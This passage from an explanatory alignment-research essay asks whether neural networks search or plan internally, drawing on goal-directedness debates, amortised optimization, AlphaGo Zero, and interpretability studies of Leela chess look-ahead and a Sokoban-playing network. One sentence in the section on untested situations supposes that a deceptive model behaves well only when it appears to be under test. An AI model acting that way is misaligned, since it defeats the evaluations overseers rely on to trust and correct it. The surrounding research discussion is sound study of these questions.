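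Another objection is that the definition includes too much outside AI. A commenter pointed out that spreading bacteria and runaway global warming would qualify, although they call for very different precautions. The commenter proposed that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is a sensible addition to a definition of dangerous AI, and it still does not require search.

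### Situations nobody has tried

A behavioural test covers only the situations that someone tries. If thirty features of a situation can each be present or absent, there are about a billion combinations, and a million tests would cover fewer than one in a thousand of them. Testing is even less informative if the model is deceptive, because it may behave well whenever it seems to be under test.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi argues that when people talk about goal-directedness, they care about a range of possible behaviours, and that even a definition based on internal structure would matter because of the behaviour it implied. On this view, researchers look inside a network to predict what it will do in situations they have not tried. That is reasonable, but it means anyone who wants to make such a prediction may still need to know whether the network searches.

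Gao gives two reasons why search may matter. The first is that a short search procedure may be simpler than a large collection of rules that produces the same behaviour, and training may favour simpler models. In that case, he says, only the models that search would really matter. This is a large concession, because his wider class would then contain few additional models in practice. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues against the simplicity premise.

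His second reason is that a model made of learned rules may fail in unfamiliar situations, while a searching model is more likely to stay skilled. A co-author of the 2019 paper gave Demski a similar reason. Gao says this depends on the rules, since some may keep working in new situations.

Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that a system can overcome new obstacles only if it has some model of why actions lead to outcomes and chooses its actions for the outcomes it intends. If he is right, a very capable system must have this kind of internal structure, whatever definition we use. Flint's tree is a counterexample to the broadest version of this claim, because it recovers from a cut without any model of outcomes. But trees have evolved under that kind of damage, while scientists regularly meet problems that neither they nor their ancestors have faced. Gillen's argument is therefore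 more convincing for research than for obstacles in general. It also does not show that the system must compare several candidates.

Someone replied to Gillen that a system can be able to work towards goals without having one fixed goal in every context. Gillen accepted the distinction but doubted that such a system would stay that way. His example was a person who drops everything whenever they see ice cream. That person will get less done, notice this and try to change. Gillen argued that competent research requires some long-term goals, which would create similar pressure to remove conflicting ones, though he was unsure how strong that pressure would be.

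### Where the goal is stored

Behaviour also does not show how a system works or where it stores a goal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this with two kinds of simple machine. A deterministic machine has exactly one next state for each input, while a nondeterministic one can have several. A deterministic machine can emulate a nondeterministic one, so the two behave alike even though their mechanisms differ.

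Flint replies that some systems have no separate place for a goal. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is what optimizes for money. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. He still thinks it is worth measuring how retargetable a system is. A few changes to a robot's memory might make it move the ball to a different place, while changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells.

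The reply works for trees, but it does not help an engineer who wants to correct a network that pursues the wrong goal. She needs to know whether she can change one component or has to retrain much of the network. Demski gives another reason to look for a stored goal. One bad behaviour learned by a model gives little reason to expect others that serve the same end, unless the model represents that end explicitly. He thinks explicit goals may therefore be more useful to study than search, though he still wants to prevent harmful steering of any kind.

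*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems with both behavioural tests and attempts to find goals inside a model, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if they are right, once an experimenter has chosen a target and a set of disturbances, anyone can still check how often the system reaches that target. But a system that fails to reach it may be reliably reaching another that nobody thought to test.

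## Whether approximating the result of a search is searching

A network can learn to predict the moves that a search program would choose. If it predicts them well enough, a behavioural test can hardly tell the two apart. Knowing how the network was trained doesn't settle whether it searches, because it could match the program's moves by storing search results, by learning rules that usually agree with them, or by carrying out a search of its own.

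### Solving the problem or fitting the answers

AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, separates two ways of getting good answers. A direct optimizer works on each problem when it arises. Given a problem x and a loss L(x, y), which measures how bad an answer y is, it computes

y*(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y),

which is the answer with the lowest loss. For the next problem it starts again. Millidge's standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a new tree for each decision.

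An amortised optimizer does the expensive work in advance. It requires a dataset D of problems with good answers, and a function f with adjustable weights φ, such as a neural network. Training finds

φ* = argmin over φ of the average over D of ℓ( y*, f_φ(x) ),

where ℓ measures how far the function's answer is from the recorded one. Each new problem then takes a single run of f. The name refers to spreading the cost of training over many later uses. Millidge writes both formulas for Bayesian inference, where the answer describes a probability distribution, but the same contrast applies to moves in a game.

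Suppose the task is to find the square root of x by finding the positive y that minimizes (y² − x)². A direct optimizer could run gradient descent for each x. An amortised optimizer might instead fit a straight line to three solved cases, (1, 1), (4, 2) and (9, 3), which gives y = 0.857 + 0.245x. Computing y from this line takes one multiplication and one addition. For x = 2 the result is 1.35, close to the correct 1.41, but for x = 100 it is about 25, although the answer is 10.

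Millidge's definition calls for solved examples, but a function can also be trained without them. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes a regression-based loss, which measures the distance to a known solution, and an objective-based loss, which measures the objective L(x, f(x)) directly and so needs no solved examples. The choice affects what the function learns, because a regression-based loss ignores how good the answers are, as Amos points out in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022). For x = 4, a regression-based loss treats the answers 1 and 3 alike because they are equally far from the known solution 2, even though the objective (y² − x)² is 9 for y = 1 and 25 for y = 3.

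Training an amortised optimizer therefore doesn't require solved examples, though they are one way to do it. A system counts as an amortised optimizer if the optimizing happens during training and the trained function then maps problems to answers.

### Unlimited compute and unfamiliar problems

Millidge claims that the two kinds of optimizer would reach different answers even with unlimited compute. A direct optimizer would find the best answer to the problem, while an amortised one would find the best prediction of the answer given its dataset. In the square-root example, the line stays the same however long the computer runs. A more flexible function doesn't necessarily help. The quadratic curve that fits all three examples perfectly gives −124 for x = 100.

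Millidge applies this to a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain only present-day speculation about what such a book might say. A model that fits the data better will produce speculation that is more convincing but no closer to the real solution.

The second claim is that on unfamiliar problems, a direct optimizer with enough compute can do things unlike anything it has done before, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its function generalises. Millidge expects an amortised optimizer's behaviour to stay near what it learned. He concludes that amortised systems are likely to be much safer, because sudden jumps in ability are less likely. He expects advanced AI to be a mixture of the two, mostly amortised, but says he is highly uncertain. He sees people as a mixture too, much as Hubinger does.

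Both claims run into difficulty if the trained function solves problems itself. Imagine that training on the three square roots produced a network with five layers, each of which replaces an estimate y with

(y + x/y) / 2,

starting from 1. This is Newton's method. The network gets all three training problems almost exactly right, and for x = 100 it returns 10.03. Its training was amortised, but it works on each problem when it arises and generalises accordingly. It also has a limit that an ordinary direct optimizer doesn't, because it cannot take a sixth step. For x = 1,000,000 it returns about 31,261, although the answer is 1,000.

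Millidge himself raised the possibility that amortised training could produce a direct optimizer inside the network, because for some problems the best way to predict the answer may be to solve the problem. He thought a fixed number of layers would make a powerful one hard to build, but Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputed this. Millidge noted that a language model can get around the limit by writing out a chain of thought, which he regarded as a very basic form of direct optimization.

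Calling a network "amortised" therefore describes how it was trained, not what it computes in a forward pass. The label supports Millidge's conclusion about safety only if someone has checked that the network contains no solver of its own.

### Networks that copy a tree search

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combines both kinds of optimization. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the result. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, in which the network suggests moves to try and evaluates the new positions. The search returns its own probabilities π(a), which depend on how often it visited each move. Training then minimizes

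l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes the network for giving moves different probabilities than the search did, and the third discourages large weights θ.

Suppose a position has three moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search visits the second move 1,280 times and the others 160 times each, so π is 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The second term of the loss is 1.19. Its minimum is 0.64, which it reaches when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. After enough training, the network gives the second move the highest probability without any simulations.

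The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves for the network to copy. This undermines Millidge's claim about unlimited compute, which assumes a fixed dataset. In AlphaGo Zero, more compute also produces better data. Go has a finite number of positions, so with unlimited compute the searches could solve all of them, and a large enough network could learn every solution. Direct and amortised optimization would then give the same answers.

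The claim holds up better when the dataset is fixed. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program overtook the program that used it within the first day of training. Predicting human moves more accurately did not make up for the limits of those moves.

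The tree still contributes a lot after training. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. When the researchers removed the tree and always played the network's most probable move, the rating fell to 3,055. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75% of their games. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Yet the network alone was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used a tree search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

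Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search a network could learn by copying alone. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine and produced 15.3 billion values. Their largest network had 270 million weights. Given a position and a legal move, it learned to predict which of 128 bands contained Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning.

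In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of the puzzles in one test, and only 1.33% of those puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

The network was still much weaker than Stockfish, which it was trained to imitate. Its Elo rating in the researchers' tournament was 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish. It also saw the current position but almost none of the game's history, so it needed a workaround to avoid draws by repetition. The training data gave every forced checkmate that Stockfish found a value of 100%, whether it took two moves or ten, so the network had no reason to prefer the faster win.

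An ordinary program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. In another version, the program tries each move, has the network evaluate the resulting position, and chooses the move whose position is worst for the opponent. That is a search one move deep, so when the researchers describe the network as playing without explicit search, they mean without a tree that extends further.

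Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source chess program, with different amounts of search around their networks. The table shows tournament ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

| Program | Network picks the move in one run | Program evaluates the position after each legal move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
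| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

More search makes both Leela and AlphaZero stronger. But when Leela's network chooses a move in a single run, it is 300 points stronger than AlphaZero looking one move ahead. Either Leela's network has much better rules of thumb, or it does some of the looking ahead internally.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the second possibility by studying a Leela network without tree search. The network had been trained on the tree searches of an earlier model. On tactical puzzles, it is about as strong as the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, though weaker than the strongest Leela networks. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the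 64 squares, so researchers can change what it represents about one square and leave the others alone.

The researchers wanted positions that simple rules would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both sides' moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves in that line. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

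In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that they kept only puzzles that Leela solved because they then know which later moves to look for. If Leela plays a wrong move, it may be representing any of many incorrect lines. The results therefore describe Leela at its best on hard tactical positions, and the researchers do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square that the first move went to, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

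In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a pawn. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, so that the difference would be one simple rules tend to miss. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.

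Replacing the activations for the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

They then looked at how this information travels between squares, which in a transformer happens through attention heads. Each head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, which sets how much one square receives from the other. Leela has 360 heads with 4,096 weights each, or about 1.5 million weights in all. In one head, called L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination was often unusually large. Setting this weight to zero lowered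 the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

Other heads seem to compute what a future move would do. The researchers found heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In the knight puzzle, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack. The researchers blocked this kind of flow in puzzles whose best line continued past the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

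Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The accuracy is high partly because the positions were selected to have a predictable reply from the opponent and only one good continuation. The probe result alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons that apply to any probe, but together with the interventions it makes a good case that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

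Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and distinguish it from search. They say look-ahead can follow a single line of play, whereas search would compare several, and they did not test whether Leela does that. They also do not give a full account of the algorithm. A sceptic could say that Leela has learned an attacking pattern involving both g6 and h4, and that h4 matters because it is part of the pattern. This explanation becomes less plausible the more widely the same mechanism applies.

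### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. In most types of five-move puzzle, changing the activations for the fifth move's destination affected the choice of the first move. A probe for the seventh move was much less accurate, though still better than one trained on a random network. Cruz puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about seven moves.

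The head L12H12 appears again in these longer lines. It responds most when two moves in a row land on the same square, as in a sacrifice and capture, and the next move goes somewhere else. Cruz found signs of this both in the first three moves and later in the line, and infers that Leela has learned a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. This counts against one stored pattern per position. But the mechanism is tied to particular kinds of move sequence, whereas a textbook tree search would handle them all with the same code. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't.

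The role of the opponent's moves is also unclear. Probes could decode them from Leela's activations, but changing the activations at their destination squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of other moves. A chess search has to consider the replies that would refute its plan. Leela may use this information in a form the interventions missed, or the replies in these puzzles may be so obvious that it does not need to compute them.

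Cruz then tested whether Leela considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines, A and B, to which Leela gave similar probabilities. Disrupting the activations for B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and the reverse was also true. If Leela followed only one line, the third move of the other should not matter. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

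This chess experiment comes closest to showing a search inside the network, but it doesn't show that the network compares lines. Leela's move probabilities must sum to one, so anything that lowers support for B automatically makes A more likely. The network could build support for each move independently, without ever comparing the two lines, and the results would look the same. Cruz also says that the experiments cannot definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

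### When other preferences override the look-ahead

Leela can also represent a winning line and play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network by switching off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and recording the move it then picked. Its playing strength rose from an Elo of 1,082 after layer 10 to 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last, and 2,268 with every layer in place.

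The researchers call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer picked the winning move and the final layer replaced it. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The right move usually began a forcing attack, and 87.3% of the lines involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, Leela played a quiet move instead. Its value head, which predicts who will win, rated the winning move above the move Leela played in 97.0% of the puzzles.

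Sandmann and colleagues first tested whether look-ahead had failed by repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's destination still had an unusually large influence, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

This does not prove that look-ahead found the answer every time. About three quarters of the correct moves were checks, and some earlier layers simply favor checks, so a layer could pick the winning move only because it was a check. The researchers also selected forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, the move stayed first, perhaps because look-ahead used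 other connections or because simpler rules were enough.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play had displaced the winning move. Safe play is sensible in most games but wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. They used formulas from an older version of Stockfish to measure how much each layer's preferred moves would change features such as the king's safety. The earlier layers favoured attack, and the late ones moved towards safety.

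They then changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela's success rate on a set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used when choosing the change.

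The experiment shows that preferences of this kind affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that the change uncovered solutions Leela had already computed, because the change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward bold play, so making any player bolder should help. Still, the change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set, nearly twice the rate for puzzles that no layer had solved, which suggests that Leela had already computed part of the solution to many of them.

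Leela learned to copy a tree search, so the search itself might have favored the quiet moves. To check, the researchers ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles, so a faithful copy would have played it. These positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a preference that had worked elsewhere. When Leela ran with its tree search, it recovered the winning moves given enough search, but the final layer's preferences made this take longer.

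This fits Millidge's view that an amortised system stays close to what it has learned, even though this one also contains some look-ahead.

### How the four positions classify these networks

None of the four positions counts a system as searching just because it was trained on search results, since the same training could produce a table of stored answers. They disagree about what else is needed.

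If search is defined by candidates, AlphaGo Zero with its tree is a clear case. The program that Ruoss and colleagues built scores every legal move, but its playing strength does not show whether the scores come from predicted consequences, as Vendrov's stricter sense of evaluation requires. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found follows one line, so it is not search under this definition. Cruz's two lines would count as a very small search if each line's later moves serve as its evaluation. A search is also supposed to return an option that scored well, but in the forgotten puzzles Leela plays a move that its own value head rates below the winning one.

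Wentworth's definition excludes all of these networks on present evidence, since each plays a single game with a single aim. Sandmann and colleagues' change to layer 13 gave Leela a bolder style but did not change its aim of winning. A better test would be to find a change that makes Leela aim to keep as many pawns as possible, and see whether it still plays skilfully for that goal.

People who see search and heuristics as two ends of a range would expect a network like Leela, which has some look-ahead specialised to certain kinds of position, and learned preferences that compete with it in the last layers. This view fits the experiments most easily, though partly because it rules out so little. A network that ran the same tree search in every position would fit it less well, but the differences Cruz found between kinds of puzzle make that unlikely for Leela.

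On the behavioural view, it matters little which of these networks searches, since all three steer games towards a win, as Gao said of AlphaGo's network. The forgotten puzzles give this view some support, because anyone who used Leela's look-ahead to predict its moves would have been wrong in thousands of positions. But someone who watched only the moves would have concluded that Leela could not solve those puzzles, although a single change to its activations made it solve most of them.

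## How planning in a compressed space differs from breadth-first and depth-first search

Compressed planning is planning over a representation that has fewer possibilities than the original problem. It changes the options being considered, while breadth-first and depth-first search differ only in the order in which they consider them. A chess player planning an attack, for example, often thinks in larger units, such as "open the file in front of the king", and works out the moves later. "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested the chess network Leela for particular moves to particular squares. A network that planned in larger units might show little sign of it in its activations for any one square.

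### Narrowing the options before comparing them

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) agree with Wentworth that people rarely solve hard problems by listing complete solutions. People instead work with abstract versions of the problem, or look first at what any solution would have to satisfy. NicholasKees and janus therefore describe search by its result, which is narrowing a large space of possible solutions to one that meets some criterion. Picking one of 2ᴺ candidates takes N bits of information, and they ask where those bits come from.

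Many of the bits needed to select an option can come from the representation. In chess, suppose each of White's eight pawns stays on its own file, where it can stand on any of six squares. That allows 6⁸ = 1,679,616 arrangements, so picking one takes about 20.7 bits. A player who thinks only in terms of 64 common pawn structures needs 6 bits to pick one. Her vocabulary supplies the other 14.7 before she compares any two positions. She had to learn those structures from earlier games, much as an amortised optimizer does its heavy computation during training.

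The evidence that people do this comes from research on chess memory, which Adriaan de Groot began in the 1940s and William Chase and Herbert Simon built on in 1973. As NicholasKees and janus summarize it, masters remember positions better than novices because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. A master might remember one formation and its location instead of several separate pawns. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random, which suggests that masters have no chunks for most of the arrangements that never come up in play.

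No code can give every ten-bit string its own shorter name, because there are 1,024 ten-bit strings and only 1,023 shorter strings, counting the empty one. A code that loses no information can therefore shorten the common strings only if it leaves some of the others the same length or makes them longer.

Other chess concepts leave out information. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. Pins can occur all over the board, so a player who notes one may ignore exactly where the pieces stand. She could not rebuild the position from this description, but she can use it to come up with promising moves. This is because good plans make up a larger share of the smaller space. The method works only if the smaller space still contains a good plan. She will not find the best pawn structure if it is not among the 64 she compares.

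### Searching among constraints

A planner can also narrow the options by considering things that are not themselves solutions, such as threats. Suppose a player has 35 legal moves and her opponent threatens checkmate on the next turn. She could test all 35 moves, or she could start from the threat, work out what would stop it, and find the three moves that do. Narrowing 35 moves to three gives about 3.5 bits of information. NicholasKees and janus compare such threats to bottlenecks, because every successful plan has to deal with them.

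While a player thinks about a threat, she is not yet considering a move or a plan, so anyone looking for candidate moves in her head would not find any. Constraints can also divide a problem into smaller ones, which the planner can treat in the same way. As Wentworth argued, many constraints carry over from one goal to another, so a general-purpose search can reuse them.

Working from constraints may not always be search. If the player goes from the threat to the three moves by a fixed rule, she is calculating an answer, as Gauss–Jordan elimination does. On the narrow view, she searches only if she compares several constraints, or several ways to meet one of them.

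### A twelve-step route

Compression can save much of the work of planning a route. Suppose a hiker has to plan a 12-step route with three choices at each step, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences. Breadth-first search may have to generate all of them, or 797,161 nodes including the shorter routes. Depth-first search may have to generate just as many, but it needs to store only about 37 nodes at a time.

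Now suppose the hiker has a rough map that divides the trip into four legs of three steps each and shows three possible landmarks at the end of each leg, giving 3⁴ = 81 outlines. She compares the outlines, picks one, and then plans each leg separately. Each leg has 3³ = 27 possible step sequences, so the four legs have 4 × 27 = 108. In total, she considers 81 + 108 = 189 outlines and leg sequences, compared with 531,441 complete twelve-step sequences.

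The landmarks make this possible. Without them, the end of one leg determines where the next one starts, so the number of choices is 27 × 27 × 27 × 27, or 531,441 again. Once an outline has fixed both ends of every leg, the legs no longer affect one another, and the numbers of choices are added instead of multiplied. The engineer who chose a boiler, a piston and a valve separately saved work for the same reason.

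Researchers in classical AI have studied such methods for decades. Richard Korf's work, for example, deals with subgoals, macro-operators and abstraction. In the hiker's case, the landmarks are subgoals and the rough map is an abstraction of the terrain. A macro-operator is a stored sequence of actions that a planner can use as a single action. If the hiker had already memorized the steps of every leg, each leg would be a macro-operator, and she could skip the 108 short sequences and compare only the 81 outlines.

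She can still search the map breadth-first or depth-first. A breadth-first search of the outlines would generate 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. A planner can therefore combine compression with either search order, rather than treating it as a third order.

The disadvantage is that the map may leave out something she needs. Suppose a flood closes a bridge that every outline uses, and the only route left is a detour, also 12 steps long, that passes none of the landmarks. Even if she tries every three-step sequence for each of the map's 120 legs, 3,240 sequences in all, she will wrongly conclude that there is no route. Breadth-first search would find the detour because it doesn't use landmarks. A less serious problem is that she may find a route on the map but miss a shorter one that skips the landmarks.

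| | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search | Planning with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Partial routes, one step longer each time | Partial routes, one step longer each time | Outlines made of legs, then three-step sequences |
| Held at once | Up to 531,441 | About 37 | Up to 81 outlines, then up to 27 sequences |
| Order | All routes of one length before any longer one | One route to its end, then the latest alternative | The whole outline first, then the legs in any order |
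| Discarded | Routes it has already extended | Routes that have failed | Every route the map leaves out, without examining it |
| Guarantee | A route with the fewest steps, if there is one | Some route, if there is one and the tree is finite | A route only if some outline on the map works |

### What an observer would see

A researcher who could watch breadth-first search form a plan would see the set of places reached spread outward one step at a time. With depth-first search, she would see a single route grow, back up from dead ends and grow again. When the hiker plans with her map, a few landmarks would appear first, far apart. The gaps between them would then fill in, perhaps starting with the last leg.

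A researcher testing for a frontier would look for places one step beyond those the planner has already explored, but there are none while the hiker is comparing outlines. If the researcher looked instead for whole plans, with all 12 steps, they would find nothing until the hiker had worked out the last leg. By then only one plan would be left, which the researcher could easily mistake for a memorized route. Even a probe for the fifth step would fail at first, although the hiker might already have chosen a landmark for the sixth.

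The test is even harder if nobody knows which landmarks the planner uses. NicholasKees and janus expect heavily compressed representations to be difficult to detect, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise. They also warn that experiments often test something narrower than the intended hypothesis. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a network proposes candidates may only test whether it proposes them in a form that a linear probe can read. A negative result is then only weak evidence against the broader hypothesis.

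Positive results can also mislead. Researchers have trained probes to read king safety from AlphaZero's activations, but such a probe might instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board. NicholasKees and janus therefore recommend tools that record a lot about a network at once, so that researchers can find out which units it uses before testing a specific hypothesis.

The warning about negative results is sound, but people could use it to dismiss any of them, since a network might always be planning in units nobody has thought of. To show that a network plans in a compressed space, researchers need to identify the units and show that changing them changes the network's actions. They have come closest with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

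### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the level impossible to finish. The standard research levels have four boxes and an eight-by-eight grid inside the outer walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) to play it. The training was model-free, meaning that the network learned from rewards and had no built-in planning routine or model of what its actions do. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The network is recurrent, so it can carry unfinished work over to the next tick and the next move. Its activations form grids that correspond to the squares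 of the level.

Guez and colleagues used the network's behaviour to judge whether it was planning. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of the standard test levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

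On the hardest levels, a larger version of the network, with nine layers, solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computing. Levin Tree Search, an explicit search program guided by a small DRC network, solved 94% but took 10 hours. We cannot tell from these results whether the larger network planned or relied on good learned rules.

### Plans as arrows on a grid

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network they had trained. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to read from the activations at each square the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off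 it. Either result could also be "never".

Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the level itself. A probe given one square's activations did almost as well as one that also used the neighbouring squares, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the level, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

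These arrows are a compressed plan because they leave out much of a full sequence of moves. The arrows for the boxes omit the agent's walks between pushes and most of the information about the order of the pushes. If each of the four boxes needs five pushes, there are about 11.7 billion possible orders for the 20 pushes. Many would be impossible to carry out, but one set of arrows covers all those that work. Unlike the hiker's outlines, the arrows include every square along a path. This helps explain why researchers could read the plan with probes on single squares. A network that planned in legs would probably be harder to read.

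Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained similar probes on another DRC network, with about 1.3 million weights, in their concurrent paper *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

Both groups then tested whether the network uses these representations. Bush and colleagues built 400 levels with a short and a long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 of the levels and for a box in the other 200. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its activations to represent "never" on the short route and added an arrow pointing along the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, with results for random changes of similar size in brackets.

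| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The levels were simple, and the researchers kept blocking the short route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 cases from difficult standard levels. Changing a box's predicted direction changed its actual direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Some failures may have been sensible, because the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's predicted direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if success with any alternative counted. The network's moves therefore depend mainly on its plan for the boxes.

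### What the network does with extra time

Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change from one tick to the next. Some paths grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets, with several growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. If the hiker's route also has three choices per step going backwards, two six-step searches, one from each end, would cover 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 sequences instead of 531,441.

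In some levels, the arrows first showed an obvious route that would not work, then changed to a longer one. In others, the network reassigned boxes to different targets. Bush and colleagues took these changes as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. These examples are only qualitative evidence, since a path could also change because one learned rule gradually overrode another.

They also forced the network to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 episodes, the arrows matched its later moves more closely as the ticks went by. In a separate experiment, they tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million training steps. The better the probes could read the arrows in a version, the more extra levels that version solved when it had time to wait.

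Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps of computation raised the network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7% and helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. It made this obviously attractive move before its plan was long enough to show that the move would block another box.

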